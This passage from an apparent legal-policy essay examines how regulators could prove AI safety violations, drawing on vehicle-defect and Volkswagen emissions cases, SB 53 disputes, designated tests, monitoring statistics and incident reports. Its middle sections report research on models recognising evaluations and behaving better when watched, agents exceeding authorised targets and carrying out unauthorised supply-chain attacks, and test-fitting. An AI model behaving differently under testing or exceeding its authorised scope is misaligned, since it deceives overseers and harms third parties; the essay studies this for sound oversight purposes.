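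Finally, GM could answer the complaints with test results. GM and NHTSA had tested 302 X-cars, including 71 that had drawn complaints, and 528 comparable cars. The X-cars' rear wheels were no more likely to lock early than those of the other cars, and no test reproduced what the drivers had described. NHTSA objected that tests could not show that thousands of skids had never happened. The court answered that the tests were relevant to what had caused the skids, because they made a fault in the car less probable.

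The D.C. Circuit said complaints alone might be enough in another case. It also did not require NHTSA to give an engineering explanation, although the judge could consider the lack of one. But a large number of reports does not prove causation. The court pointed to an earlier investigation in which NHTSA had received over 23,000 reports of Ford cars slipping from park into reverse. The agency settled that case without a recall because the drivers' own actions made a defect hard to prove.

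A log that contains usable instructions for making a toxic chemical is like the broken wheels, because anyone qualified to read it can see the failure. A case in which a user becomes dangerously ill or commits a crime after months of conversations with a chatbot is more like the skids, because the model may be one of many causes. The *Wheels* presumption would suit the first kind of case much better than the second.

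The two tracks can also give manufacturers conflicting incentives. NHTSA's brake standard at the time measured how quickly a car stopped and did not specify which wheels should lock first. The D.C. Circuit observed that this implicitly encouraged carmakers to let the rear wheels lock first. NHTSA then alleged that this tendency was part of a defect. Supporters of an exclusive test could fairly cite this conflict as a reason to distrust a separate defect track.

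### Proving that a developer broke its own rules

Process duties seem to avoid these problems because an enforcer can compare what a developer promised with what it did, without estimating how often its model misbehaves. California's SB 53 takes this approach furthest by making a large developer's own published framework binding. The comparison can still be difficult, as the first public allegations under the law show.

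In February 2026, The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its main policy on severe risks, sorts models by dangerous capability. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, the safety report published with the model, stated that this was the first launch OpenAI was treating as "High" in cybersecurity and that OpenAI was "activating the associated safeguards". It added that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

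In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reports that the Midas Project read the framework as requiring special safeguards against deception and sabotage of safety research for any model rated High in cybersecurity. The group argued that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also operate independently for long periods. It added that its tests and internal experts had found no sign that GPT-5.3-Codex could do so.

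The documents established how OpenAI had rated the model, but the framework still had to be interpreted. If OpenAI's reading was right, the alleged breach of a process duty would also depend on how capable the model was of acting autonomously. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this and relied on proxy tests. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI therefore couldn't prove that the model lacked that ability. In court, however, the Attorney General would have to prove a violation.

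The fair notice principle might help OpenAI less than it helped General Electric, because OpenAI wrote this rule itself and could have clarified it before the release, as The Midas Project pointed out. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous. No court has decided how to read an unclear framework under SB 53.

The Midas Project made a simpler allegation in September. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May to meet the company's legal duties, has risk tiers for four dangers: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had promised to assign each new model a tier in every category. The safety reports for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6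 Astra mentioned no tiers. OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach and that the newer document explained how its practices fitted legal requirements.

This allegation is much closer to what supporters of process duties have in mind, since it doesn't depend on how any of the models behaves. If the framework requires OpenAI to publish the tiers, the enforcer can prove a breach by reading three reports. If it requires OpenAI only to assign them, an internal record made before each release could clear the company, and a subpoena would show whether one exists.

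California had not announced a finding on either allegation by early December 2026. In February the Attorney General's office declined to confirm or deny an investigation. In November the state sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, accusing it of ignoring its internal policies and misleading the public about its safeguards. The state brought the claims under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not directly under SB 53. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, far below SB 53's maximum. OpenAI told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI developer had found. No court has ruled on the claims.

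### When the framework itself is weak

A developer can fully comply with a framework that is too weak to make its model safe. Tyler Johnston, who founded The Midas Project, complained in Nolan's article that SB 53 requires little more than adopting a safety plan of the company's choice, being honest about it and not violating it. A clean record under such a law proves only that the developer kept its promises.

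In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which presents The Midas Project's findings, Gallagher argues that companies have already adapted. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework instead of submitting its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher considers the framework vague and easy to satisfy because it defines risk levels without tying binding safeguards to them. In February 2026, Anthropic also dropped its voluntary commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said the company could not make such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

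Enforcement may make this worse, because precise promises are the easiest to prove broken. In August 2025, before SB 53 applied, xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and said the rule did not cover coding models. Under SB 53, breaking a similar rule could expose a company to a penalty, so a cautious lawyer would advise leaving the number out.

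Defenders of flexible frameworks reply that legislators would do worse. Gallagher cites the policy writer Dean Ball, who thinks the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. Gallagher accepts this but does not think companies should write the standards themselves. He suggests following financial accounting, where an expert nonprofit writes the rules companies must follow and a federal regulator oversees the nonprofit. Independent audits would not be enough, because an auditor who checks a company against an easy framework will usually find that the company complied.

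Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state in August to strengthen it. A legislature could strengthen such a law by requiring every framework to include certain risks, tests and safeguards, so that a vague framework would itself be a violation. The EU's AI Act instead requires providers to mitigate systemic risk regardless of what they promise. The Commission could find that a provider had fully followed its framework and still broken the law, but it would have to prove that the safeguards were inadequate, which is the kind of argument that process duties were supposed to avoid.

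## Whether designated tests show how a model behaves in use

A rule that accepts only the designated test as proof and EPA's credible-evidence rule both use that test as the benchmark for compliance. If the test is a poor guide to how the model treats ordinary users, a developer can be found compliant under either rule even though its model does harm.

An enforcer who infers from a passed test that a model behaves well in use has to assume that the test requests resemble users' requests, that the tested system is the one people use, and that the model answers testers as it answers everyone else. These assumptions can be false even when the test is long enough that luck has little effect on the result.

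### Why a pass may not carry over

A test covers only the situations that its designers chose. Suppose the invented chatbot's 5,000 test prompts are all single questions in English. Some users will write in other languages, and others will approach a dangerous topic gradually over a long conversation. Passing the test is weak evidence of how the model handles those conversations.

Two evaluations of OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra show how much results can depend on the situation tested. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Later in September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates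 advanced models, ran its own simulations. In these, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it relies on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

Both results can be right, because they concern different situations. But a regulator who had designated OpenAI's test would have seen a large improvement, while one who had designated AISI's would have seen the model get worse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) had already warned that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

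A developer can also fit its model to the test. The crudest way is to train on the published prompts, but training many versions and releasing the one that scores best can have a similar effect. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) calls this "soft manipulation" and distinguishes it from the "hard" kind, which is editing the model's parameters directly. An auditor with the training data and code can detect direct edits. Soft manipulation is much harder to detect, because retraining the released version from the same data and code produces exactly the model the developer described. The evidence is in the discarded versions, which the developer may not mention.

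This can happen even if the developer doesn't intend to cheat. Suppose it trains 20 versions of the invented chatbot, and each gives 4 harmful answers per 10,000, so each has a 13.5% chance of passing. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is about 95%, and any version that passes is no safer than the rest.

The tested system may also differ from the product. Companies add classifiers, instructions and tools to a model, and can change these more easily than the model itself. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of two Anthropic products, explains that they are the same model, except that Fable has added classifiers. Classifiers complicated the test scores of an earlier version, Fable 5. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 sent about 8% of tasks to an older model, Claude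 Opus 4.8. Another tester, Vals AI, published two sets of scores, one including the older model's answers and one counting every refusal as a failure. A law would have to specify which of these scores mattered.

Testing a model without its safeguards can make the product look more dangerous than it is, while testing it without its tools can make the product look safer, because a model that can only write text cannot delete a customer's files.

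### How well models recognise tests

The remaining assumption is that a model behaves the same way with testers as with other users. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise tests, puts this in doubt. Researchers measure this ability by asking the model whether it is being tested, searching its written reasoning, or examining its internal activity.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) tested in *EvalDetectBench* whether models can tell tests from real use. They collected 746 records of interactions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models questions about where each record came from. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real interaction. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest, and the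 newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. The researchers treat these scores as an upper bound on how well models would recognise tests without being asked, assuming the models answered honestly. They did not measure whether recognition changed the models' behaviour.

Models also mention testing without being asked. Li and colleagues cite a finding by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about evaluations in up to a third of runs in Apollo's scheming tests. They also cite Anthropic's finding that such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's system card for the later Sonnet 5 reports significantly more of them than in earlier models.

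OpenAI tracks a related behaviour that it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. OpenAI detects this by having another model read the reasoning. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that GPT-6 Astra showed metagaming in at least 50% of runs of one contrived scenario. The post argues that the model probably recognised the test more often than that, because a more capable model might notice a test without mentioning it.

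Some of the increase seems to come from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results on practice tasks. In *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3*, AISI and the research company Goodfire compared two open models, OLMo 3 and OLMo 3.1. OLMo 3.1 had about three more weeks of this training but otherwise shared OLMo 3's data and starting point, and its output referred to testing nearly twice as often. A developer could therefore unintentionally make its model more aware of being tested.

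Counting remarks about being tested misses cases where a model detects a test but doesn't mention it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters using a probe, a simple calculation that reads a signal from a model's internal activity. The probe distinguished tests from real requests in all six models, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet when the models answered 1,000 prompts from an honesty test three times each, at least 93.9% of each model's outputs showed no sign of awareness. The strength of the internal signal hardly predicted which outputs would mention a test.

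Anthropic's reports fit this pattern. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, says internal analysis found that the model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. For the later Mythos 5, Anthropic described test awareness as "significant, and not always verbalized". So when a developer shows that its model rarely mentioned being tested, this is weak evidence that the model did not recognise the test.

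### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model can recognise a test and still behave as usual, in which case the test remains informative. The invented chatbot, with its rate of 4 per 10,000, would still have only a 13.5% chance of passing if it recognised every prompt but treated testers like users. But if it recognises 80% of the test prompts and refuses all of those, its rate during the test falls to 0.8 per 10,000 and its chance of passing rises to

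(1 − 0.00008)⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.67, or about 67%.

An enforcer who wants to discount a pass therefore needs evidence about how the model behaves as well as whether it recognised the test. Some of the best evidence comes from steering, which means altering a model's internal activity while it works. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk from November 2025, describes how Anthropic suppressed internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned testing less and misbehaved more, as one would expect if it had been behaving better because it suspected a test.

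Steering may, however, change more than a model's awareness of being tested. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) identified the 5,000 neurons most closely associated with remarks about testing in each of several open models. The models originally made such remarks in 12.6% to 51.8% of runs, depending on the model and test. Holding those neurons at their ordinary levels cut the rate to 1.4% or less. One model, QwQ-32B, also refused fewer harmful requests, even in runs where it would not have mentioned a test anyway. The loss of the remarks explained only 4% to 10% of the fall in refusals, while about half came from the same neurons' direct contribution to refusal. An experimenter who suppresses awareness this way may therefore also suppress refusal directly, and so overestimate how much recognising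 a test changes behaviour.

Other experiments have produced conflicting results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing reasoning about tests changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which it had at most small effects on open models' answers. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that the ability to detect a test was only weakly linked to a change in behaviour, but it examined behaviour in depth in just one model.

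Recognising a test can also make a model look less safe. *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace* analysed 32,170 runs. When the instructions said that safety researchers would review the response, Claude Opus 4.7 became about 34 percentage points less likely to refuse harmful requests, while Qwen3-235B became 22 points more likely to refuse. Neither model mentioned the evaluation in its reasoning. OpenAI researchers suggest that results like Claude's may occur when a model correctly recognises a safety test but wrongly concludes that testers will reward it for following every instruction.

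*The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace* also compared prompts labelled as tests with prompts labelled as ordinary use. Six models from four companies refused the test prompts more often, by 7.5 to 13 points, and the difference was statistically significant for five of them. The two sets of prompts may differ in other ways, such as how dangerous the requests are, so the models' recognizing tests may not explain the whole gap.

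There is strong evidence that leading models can often recognise tests, and fairly good evidence that signs of a test change how some models behave. This evidence does not give courts a single discount to apply to every pass. Someone has to measure the effect for the particular model and test, and the developer is usually in the best position to do that. Evaluators can also decline to draw a conclusion. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that would not give an alignment assessment of an Anthropic model because the model remarked on being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable. If a law accepted only such a test as proof, the enforcer would have no other evidence to use.

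### Audits that hide the test

A provider may also recognise a test and answer it selectively. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) recounts a Reuters report that Meta did this when Japanese regulators searched its public advertisement library for scams. Meta tracked the regulators' keywords, ran the same searches and deleted the scam advertisements it found, so the regulators saw fewer of them than users did.

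The researchers propose an audit that hides from the provider which answers are being checked. The auditor and the provider first agree on a long list of cases, and the provider commits to an answer for each. The auditor then collects a random sample of the answers using private information retrieval, a cryptographic method of looking up database entries without revealing which ones. The sample includes a few check cases whose true answers the auditor already knows, perhaps because it submitted them to the public service. If the provider has changed the answer to a check case, the auditor will detect the change.

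They work this out for programs that give yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. The rule limits the gap between two groups' approval rates to ε, and the program's real gap is d. In an ordinary audit, a dishonest provider must change at least

(d − ε) × n

answers to pass, where n is the number of audited cases from the smaller group. Suppose the rule allows a gap of 25 percentage points, the real gap is 26, and the auditor checks 400 cases, half from each group. The provider needs to change only two answers. With five check cases, each with an 80% chance of going unrecognised, the auditor would have about a 2% chance of catching it.

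Now suppose the provider has to answer 2,000 cases without knowing which 400 count. To be at least 95% sure of passing, it can change

(d − ε + √(2 ln(4/0.05) / n)) × N

answers, where N is the number of cases from the smaller group on the full list. With n = 200 and N = 1,000, this comes to 220 answers, and the auditor's chance of catching the provider rises to about 37%.

That formula gives a sufficient number of changes, which may be more than the provider needs. A provider that accepts a 50% chance of passing could change about ten answers and be no more likely to be caught than in the ordinary audit. The method therefore mainly deters providers who want to be nearly certain of passing. In calculations using data on credit, criminal justice and hate speech, Godinot and colleagues found that hiding the sample often roughly doubled the chance of detection. For the hate-speech data, the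 chance stayed very small even with 50 check cases, because one group made up only about 8% of the list.

Applying this to a chatbot would be harder. A loan program gives the same applicant the same answer, so a mismatch with a check case is suspicious. A chatbot may word its answer differently each time, so the auditor would have to decide whether a difference was ordinary variation or deception. Even if the company can't see the sample, the model processes every prompt and may detect which ones are tests.

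To make tests harder for models to recognize, testers can build prompts from real use. OpenAI researchers proposed taking a real conversation, removing the last answer and having the model under test write a new one. Li and colleagues tried a version of this and found that models still rated conversations from some developers' models as more test-like than others, even when as many as nine messages had been replaced. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that awareness of being tested depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the surrounding scenario was, so designers could work on making tasks more plausible. But *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) found no clear pattern in which research tasks led a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 to mention testing, so there may be no single cue to remove.

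### The Volkswagen diesel case

Regulators have already dealt with a product that detected when it was being tested. To get approval for a car in the United States, a manufacturer runs it on rollers in a laboratory through a fixed schedule of speeds while instruments measure the exhaust. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed this test, but in September 2015 the EPA accused the company of installing software that tracked steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. When these matched the test schedule, the software ran the emission controls fully. On the road, it switched to a setting that made them less effective, and nitrogen oxide emissions rose to as much as 40 times the legal limit.

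The emissions controls had drawbacks that drivers would notice. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, explains that one of the two practical technologies traps nitrogen oxides and has to be cleared by injecting diesel fuel, which reduces fuel economy and engine performance. The other needs a urea solution, with a tank and pump to deliver it.

Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by putting portable instruments in three diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. They reported in 2014 that a Volkswagen Jetta had emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed within the limit, which made it hard to blame the instruments or the roads. The measurements led EPA and California's regulators to investigate, though they did not reveal the software. Volkswagen offered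 technical explanations and a recall that did not solve the problem. It admitted what it had done only after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesels.

The cars had passed the designated test, so EPA relied on other prohibitions. The Clean Air Act forbids selling or installing a part whose main effect is to bypass or defeat a vehicle's emission controls. EPA's regulations define a "defeat device" as one that makes the controls less effective in conditions that drivers can reasonably expect in normal use, with exceptions such as protecting the engine from damage. EPA also alleged that the certificates did not cover the cars, because the cars differed from those described in Volkswagen's applications. Coglianese and Nash, in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, put the resulting judgment at $14.7 billion.

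Coglianese and Nash compare this with an earlier case. In 1998 EPA sued the leading makers of heavy truck engines, which agreed to pay $83 million, then the largest settlement of an EPA enforcement action. The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2015) explains that the laboratory test measured emissions under more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque and averaged the results. The engines passed, but after some time on the road, their computers allegedly adjusted the fuel mix to make the engines more responsive, which increased emissions. Coglianese and Nash draw a lesson about performance-based regulation, which requires companies to pass a test but lets them decide how. Companies can use that freedom to make a real improvement at lower cost, or to improve only the test result.

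The Independent Institute, a think tank critical of regulation, objects that in the truck case EPA had approved the electronic controls and then accused the makers of "defeating" its standards, even though the engines met those standards on EPA's own tests. This is the fair notice argument again, and it is somewhat persuasive where the rules do not say how a product should behave outside the test. It is much less persuasive in Volkswagen's case, because the company's software had to identify the test to work.

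The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* notes that Volkswagen evaded the US limits for seven years despite the ban on defeat devices, long after the truck settlement had shown regulators the danger. Regulators needed measurements from outside the laboratory to find the violation.

An AI law could similarly forbid developers to make a model behave better in tests than in use. Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software for that purpose, but a model may learn to behave this way in training without anyone wanting it to. A ban that required intent would not cover such a model, but without that requirement a developer could break the law through a side effect of training that nobody yet knows how to prevent reliably. One compromise would be to require developers to measure and disclose the difference.

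Europe changed the test as well. The EU had been preparing an on-road test since 2011 and adopted the rules in 2016. The test applied to new types of car from September 2017 and to all new cars from September 2019. A car carrying portable instruments drives for 90 to 120 minutes on public roads in town, in the country and on motorways. This is still a designated test, but the traffic, weather and route vary within set bounds, so software can't simply match a fixed schedule.

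The EU kept the laboratory test and its limit of 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre for diesel cars. On the road, it first allowed 168 milligrams, 2.1 times the laboratory limit, and later reduced the allowance. Part of the allowance covered the lower accuracy of portable instruments, and part gave manufacturers time to improve their cars. An AI regulator that added tests based on real conversations would also have to choose between applying its old limit to these less controlled tests and setting a new one.

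### When a test makes a product look too dangerous

A developer can also fail a test that reveals little about its public product. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that two OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest cyber range, a computer network for testing attacks that simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive research. AISI had not planted any route into it. The models had to obtain a password record that would give them control of the research section. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

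AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what a member of the public could get the product to do. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that automated protection was running on the network's computers, but no person or AI was responding to the attack, and one Windows security feature was off because it worked badly in the simulation. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in from outside, although they still had no login details.

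Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes an official at the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cyber defence agency, as saying that the results were not proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

Other features of the test may have understated what the models can do. AISI said that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guiding the model could improve the results. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI describing the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". That description applies to the models' underlying ability, not to the public product, whose safeguards might stop most of the attack.

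The legal significance of the result depends on the developer's duty. If a law prohibited products that help users attack computer networks, the enforcer would need to show that the attack worked with the safeguards on, or that someone could get around them. If the developer had promised in its safety framework to take extra precautions with any model able to attack a hardened network, the same result would be strong evidence that the promise applied. The enforcer would then only have to prove that the precautions were missing.

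### What designated tests do best

All three models had the same network and goal in the cyber range. GPT-5.6 Sol failed, so the setup error or the missing defenders alone can't easily explain why the newer models succeeded. Records of real use rarely allow such a clean comparison, because different models attract different users with different requests.

Tests can also measure partial progress. On an earlier, easier 32-step range, AISI compared models at set limits on how much text they could process. Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps and finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, while Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps. A regulator could use results like these to see that models are getting close to a dangerous ability before any model fully has it.

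Evaluation awareness is also less of a problem when a model succeeds at a dangerous task. A model may behave well because it recognises a test, or deliberately do badly to hide what it can do, but it can't break into a well-designed test network without some ability to do so. If testers have ruled out cheating and setup errors, a success is therefore much better evidence that a model has a dangerous ability than a failure is that it lacks one.

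This matters most for rare and severe harms. A regulator can learn about mildly harmful answers from conversation records and correct the problem after a few have reached users. But it can't responsibly wait to see how often a model helps cause an epidemic or shut down a power grid. A controlled test lets it check whether the model is able to do such things while the model is still isolated from the people it could harm.

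## What monitoring records and incident reports prove

Monitoring records come from ordinary use of the product, and few users are testing it, so an enforcer has less reason to worry that the model behaved better than usual because it was being tested. But nobody reads most of the records. The invented chatbot's developer would use software to pick out suspicious conversations, and the software would make mistakes. A good incident report can explain a single event in detail, but it doesn't show how many similar requests ended harmlessly.

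### How developers make monitoring records

What a company chooses to store limits what anyone can prove later. It may keep every request and answer, a random sample, or only the conversations that a classifier flags, and it may keep nothing from business customers whose contracts forbid storage. If it keeps only flagged conversations, nobody can later check for harmful answers that the classifier missed.

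The classifier typically scores each conversation and flags those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful answers but also flags more harmless ones. Sidhu and colleagues point out that people have to check the alerts, so a large volume of them creates a lot of work. A company therefore has a legitimate reason to set the threshold high, although doing so also makes its flag count look better.

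Reviewers then read some of the flagged conversations. It makes sense for a safety team to start with the highest scores, because those conversations are the most likely to be harmful. But if 80 of the top 100 turn out to be harmful, an enforcer can't assume that 80% of the rest are too. To estimate the share across all flagged conversations, reviewers need to read a random sample of them.

The company eventually deletes its monitoring records. If it does so after 30 days, a regulator who receives a complaint two months after the event will have no records to check it against. From December 2027 at the earliest, the EU's AI Act will require providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, to keep logs for at least six months. That rule does not cover general-purpose models as such.

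Companies publish little about these choices. Sidhu and colleagues read the safety frameworks of 11 developers and found that six explicitly described monitoring their models' outputs, while the other five were ambiguous or made only a general commitment. The companies may do more than they publish, but under a law like California's SB 53, an enforcer would struggle to prove that a company had broken a vague promise to monitor.

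### From flags to a rate

Suppose the hypothetical chatbot receives 10 million requests in the hazardous category and gives a harmful answer to 1 in 10,000 of them, exactly the legal limit. The classifier catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless answers | 9,999 | 9,989,001 | 9,999,000 |
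| Total | 10,899 | 9,989,101 | 10,000,000 |

Only about 8% of the flagged answers are actually harmful. The classifier rarely flags a harmless answer, but there are 9,999 harmless answers for every harmful one, so false alarms outnumber correct flags by 11 to 1. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. An enforcer who counted every flag as a harmful answer would estimate the rate of harmful answers at about 11 per 10,000 and accuse a compliant developer of producing 11 times as many as the limit allows.

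The flag count is also a poor measure of changes in the rate of harmful answers. If that rate quadrupled to 4 per 10,000, the classifier would raise 13,596 flags, only 25% more than before.

Reading a random sample of the flags solves much of this. Suppose reviewers read 1,000 of the original 10,899 flags and find 83 harmful answers. Applying that share to all the flags gives about 905 harmful answers. The classifier misses 10% of harmful answers, so dividing by 0.9 gives an estimated total of about 1,005, or 1 per 10,000. Because of sampling error, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8 to 1.2 per 10,000, so reviewers could not tell from this sample whether a model so close to the limit was over it.

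The result also depends on the 90% figure. If the classifier really catches only 60% of harmful answers, the same 905 imply a total of about 1,500, and the model is well over the limit. A developer with a poor classifier could honestly believe that it complied.

A developer that wants to clear itself therefore has to know how many harmful answers its classifier misses, but an enforcer often doesn't, because missed answers can only add to the total. In the case with 13,596 flags, about 265 of a sample of 1,000 flagged answers would be harmful. Even at the bottom of the 95% confidence interval, there would be more than 3,200 flagged harmful answers among 10 million requests, over three times the limit, without counting the missed ones.

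Finding missed answers is slow work because they are rare. In the original example, the 9,989,101 unflagged conversations contain 100 harmful answers, so a reviewer would have to read about 100,000 conversations to expect to find one. Reading 10,000 and finding none would prove little because, at the usual 95% confidence level, the rest could still contain as many as 3,000 harmful answers.

The developer could instead feed known harmful answers to the classifier and count how many it flags, but examples written for this purpose may be easier to spot than real ones. The developer could also check the classifier against user reports. If users independently report 50 answers that reviewers confirm as harmful, and the classifier had flagged 45 of them, its catch rate is probably near 90%. But with only 50 cases, the rate could still be below 80%, and users may notice the same obvious failures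 that the classifier flags.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly confirmed 2% of the harmless flags in the first example, they would add about 200 false cases to the 900 real ones, and a model exactly at the limit would appear to exceed it. The defence would want to know how often two reviewers agreed about the same conversation.

Somebody also has to count the requests in the hazardous category, because that count is the denominator of the rate of harmful answers. If a broad definition raised the count from 10 million to 20 million by including ordinary chemistry questions that never produced a harmful answer, the measured rate would halve even though the model had not changed.

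### What an incident report can establish

One good report may be enough to prove that an event happened. If a user reports an answer as harmful and the developer's log contains the same conversation, little remains to dispute except whether the answer was harmful. A report may also establish the cause if the investigator had access to the system, its settings and the people who ran it.

An enforcer needs far more evidence to prove that a rate exceeded a limit. Suppose users report 40 harmful answers from the 10 million requests, and reviewers confirm them all. That proves a rate of at least 4 per million, but the limit is 100 per million. The enforcer would need more than 1,000 confirmed reports to prove a violation from reports alone. Few users report what they see, so the true number of harmful answers could easily be that high, but the enforcer can't prove it from these 40 reports.

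*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) separates three factors that are combined in a raw count of reports: how readily people report incidents, how much they use the system, and how often each use causes harm. If reports about the chatbot doubled while requests quadrupled, and users reported the same share of incidents in both periods, harm per request would have halved. A news story could change that share, as television coverage did with the complaints in the X-cars case.

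The method starts with a precise question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them to harm, which event counts and over what period. The analyst then estimates harm and use separately for two periods. The analyst calls the trend "escalating" if both use and harm per use are rising, and "mitigating" if use is rising but harm per use is falling. If the plausible estimates differ by a factor of more than 100, the analyst should give no estimate and call the trend unclassifiable, which is a valid finding under this method.

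Mengesha and colleagues used incident reports to estimate how many times US users sought support about suicide or self-harm from a chatbot that then encouraged it or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025 in the AI Incident Database, which draws mainly on news stories. The estimated number of harmful conversations rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Nearly all of that increase must come from three of the 2025 entries, which each described many cases. Six of the others described individual people and three described safety tests. A court that saw only the totals could easily conclude that chatbots had become thousands of times more dangerous in a year.

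The method is better suited to setting a regulator's priorities than to proving a case. It compares trends across an industry, partly because a bias in reporting matters less if it stays the same from year to year, but to punish a developer, an enforcer has to show what that developer's own system did.

US evidence rules also make some reports easier to use than others. A written complaint from someone who doesn't testify is usually hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered to prove what it asserts, and judges exclude hearsay unless an exception applies. The government can generally use a report that the developer's own staff wrote at work, because the hearsay rule doesn't exclude a party's own statements when they are used against it.

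In the EU, the reporting channels affect which reports reach the regulator. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that the AI Office's general complaints tool does not cover the duties of general-purpose model providers. Companies that build on a model cannot complain about its provider anonymously. Insiders, such as engineers and contractors, can report anonymously through a separate channel, which officials can use to send them follow-up questions. An ordinary user who receives a dangerous answer has no equivalent formal way to allege that the model's provider broke the Act.

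### The study of 480 incidents

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* shows how hard it is to prove a violation from public incident reports. The researchers began with all 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database and kept those from 2020 to 2026 that concerned the oversight of AI systems in use. They then removed cases of malicious misuse, misinformation, scams and copyright disputes, which left 480. The sample therefore omits malicious misuse, one of the main dangers that laws on advanced models address.

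They then used software to search the reports for words associated with nine requirements, taken from the EU's AI Act, its data-protection law, and a voluntary risk-management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The word "recall", for example, would count as evidence that a company had withdrawn a system. For each requirement that applied, they coded the incident as compliant, partly compliant, non-compliant, or lacking sufficient evidence.

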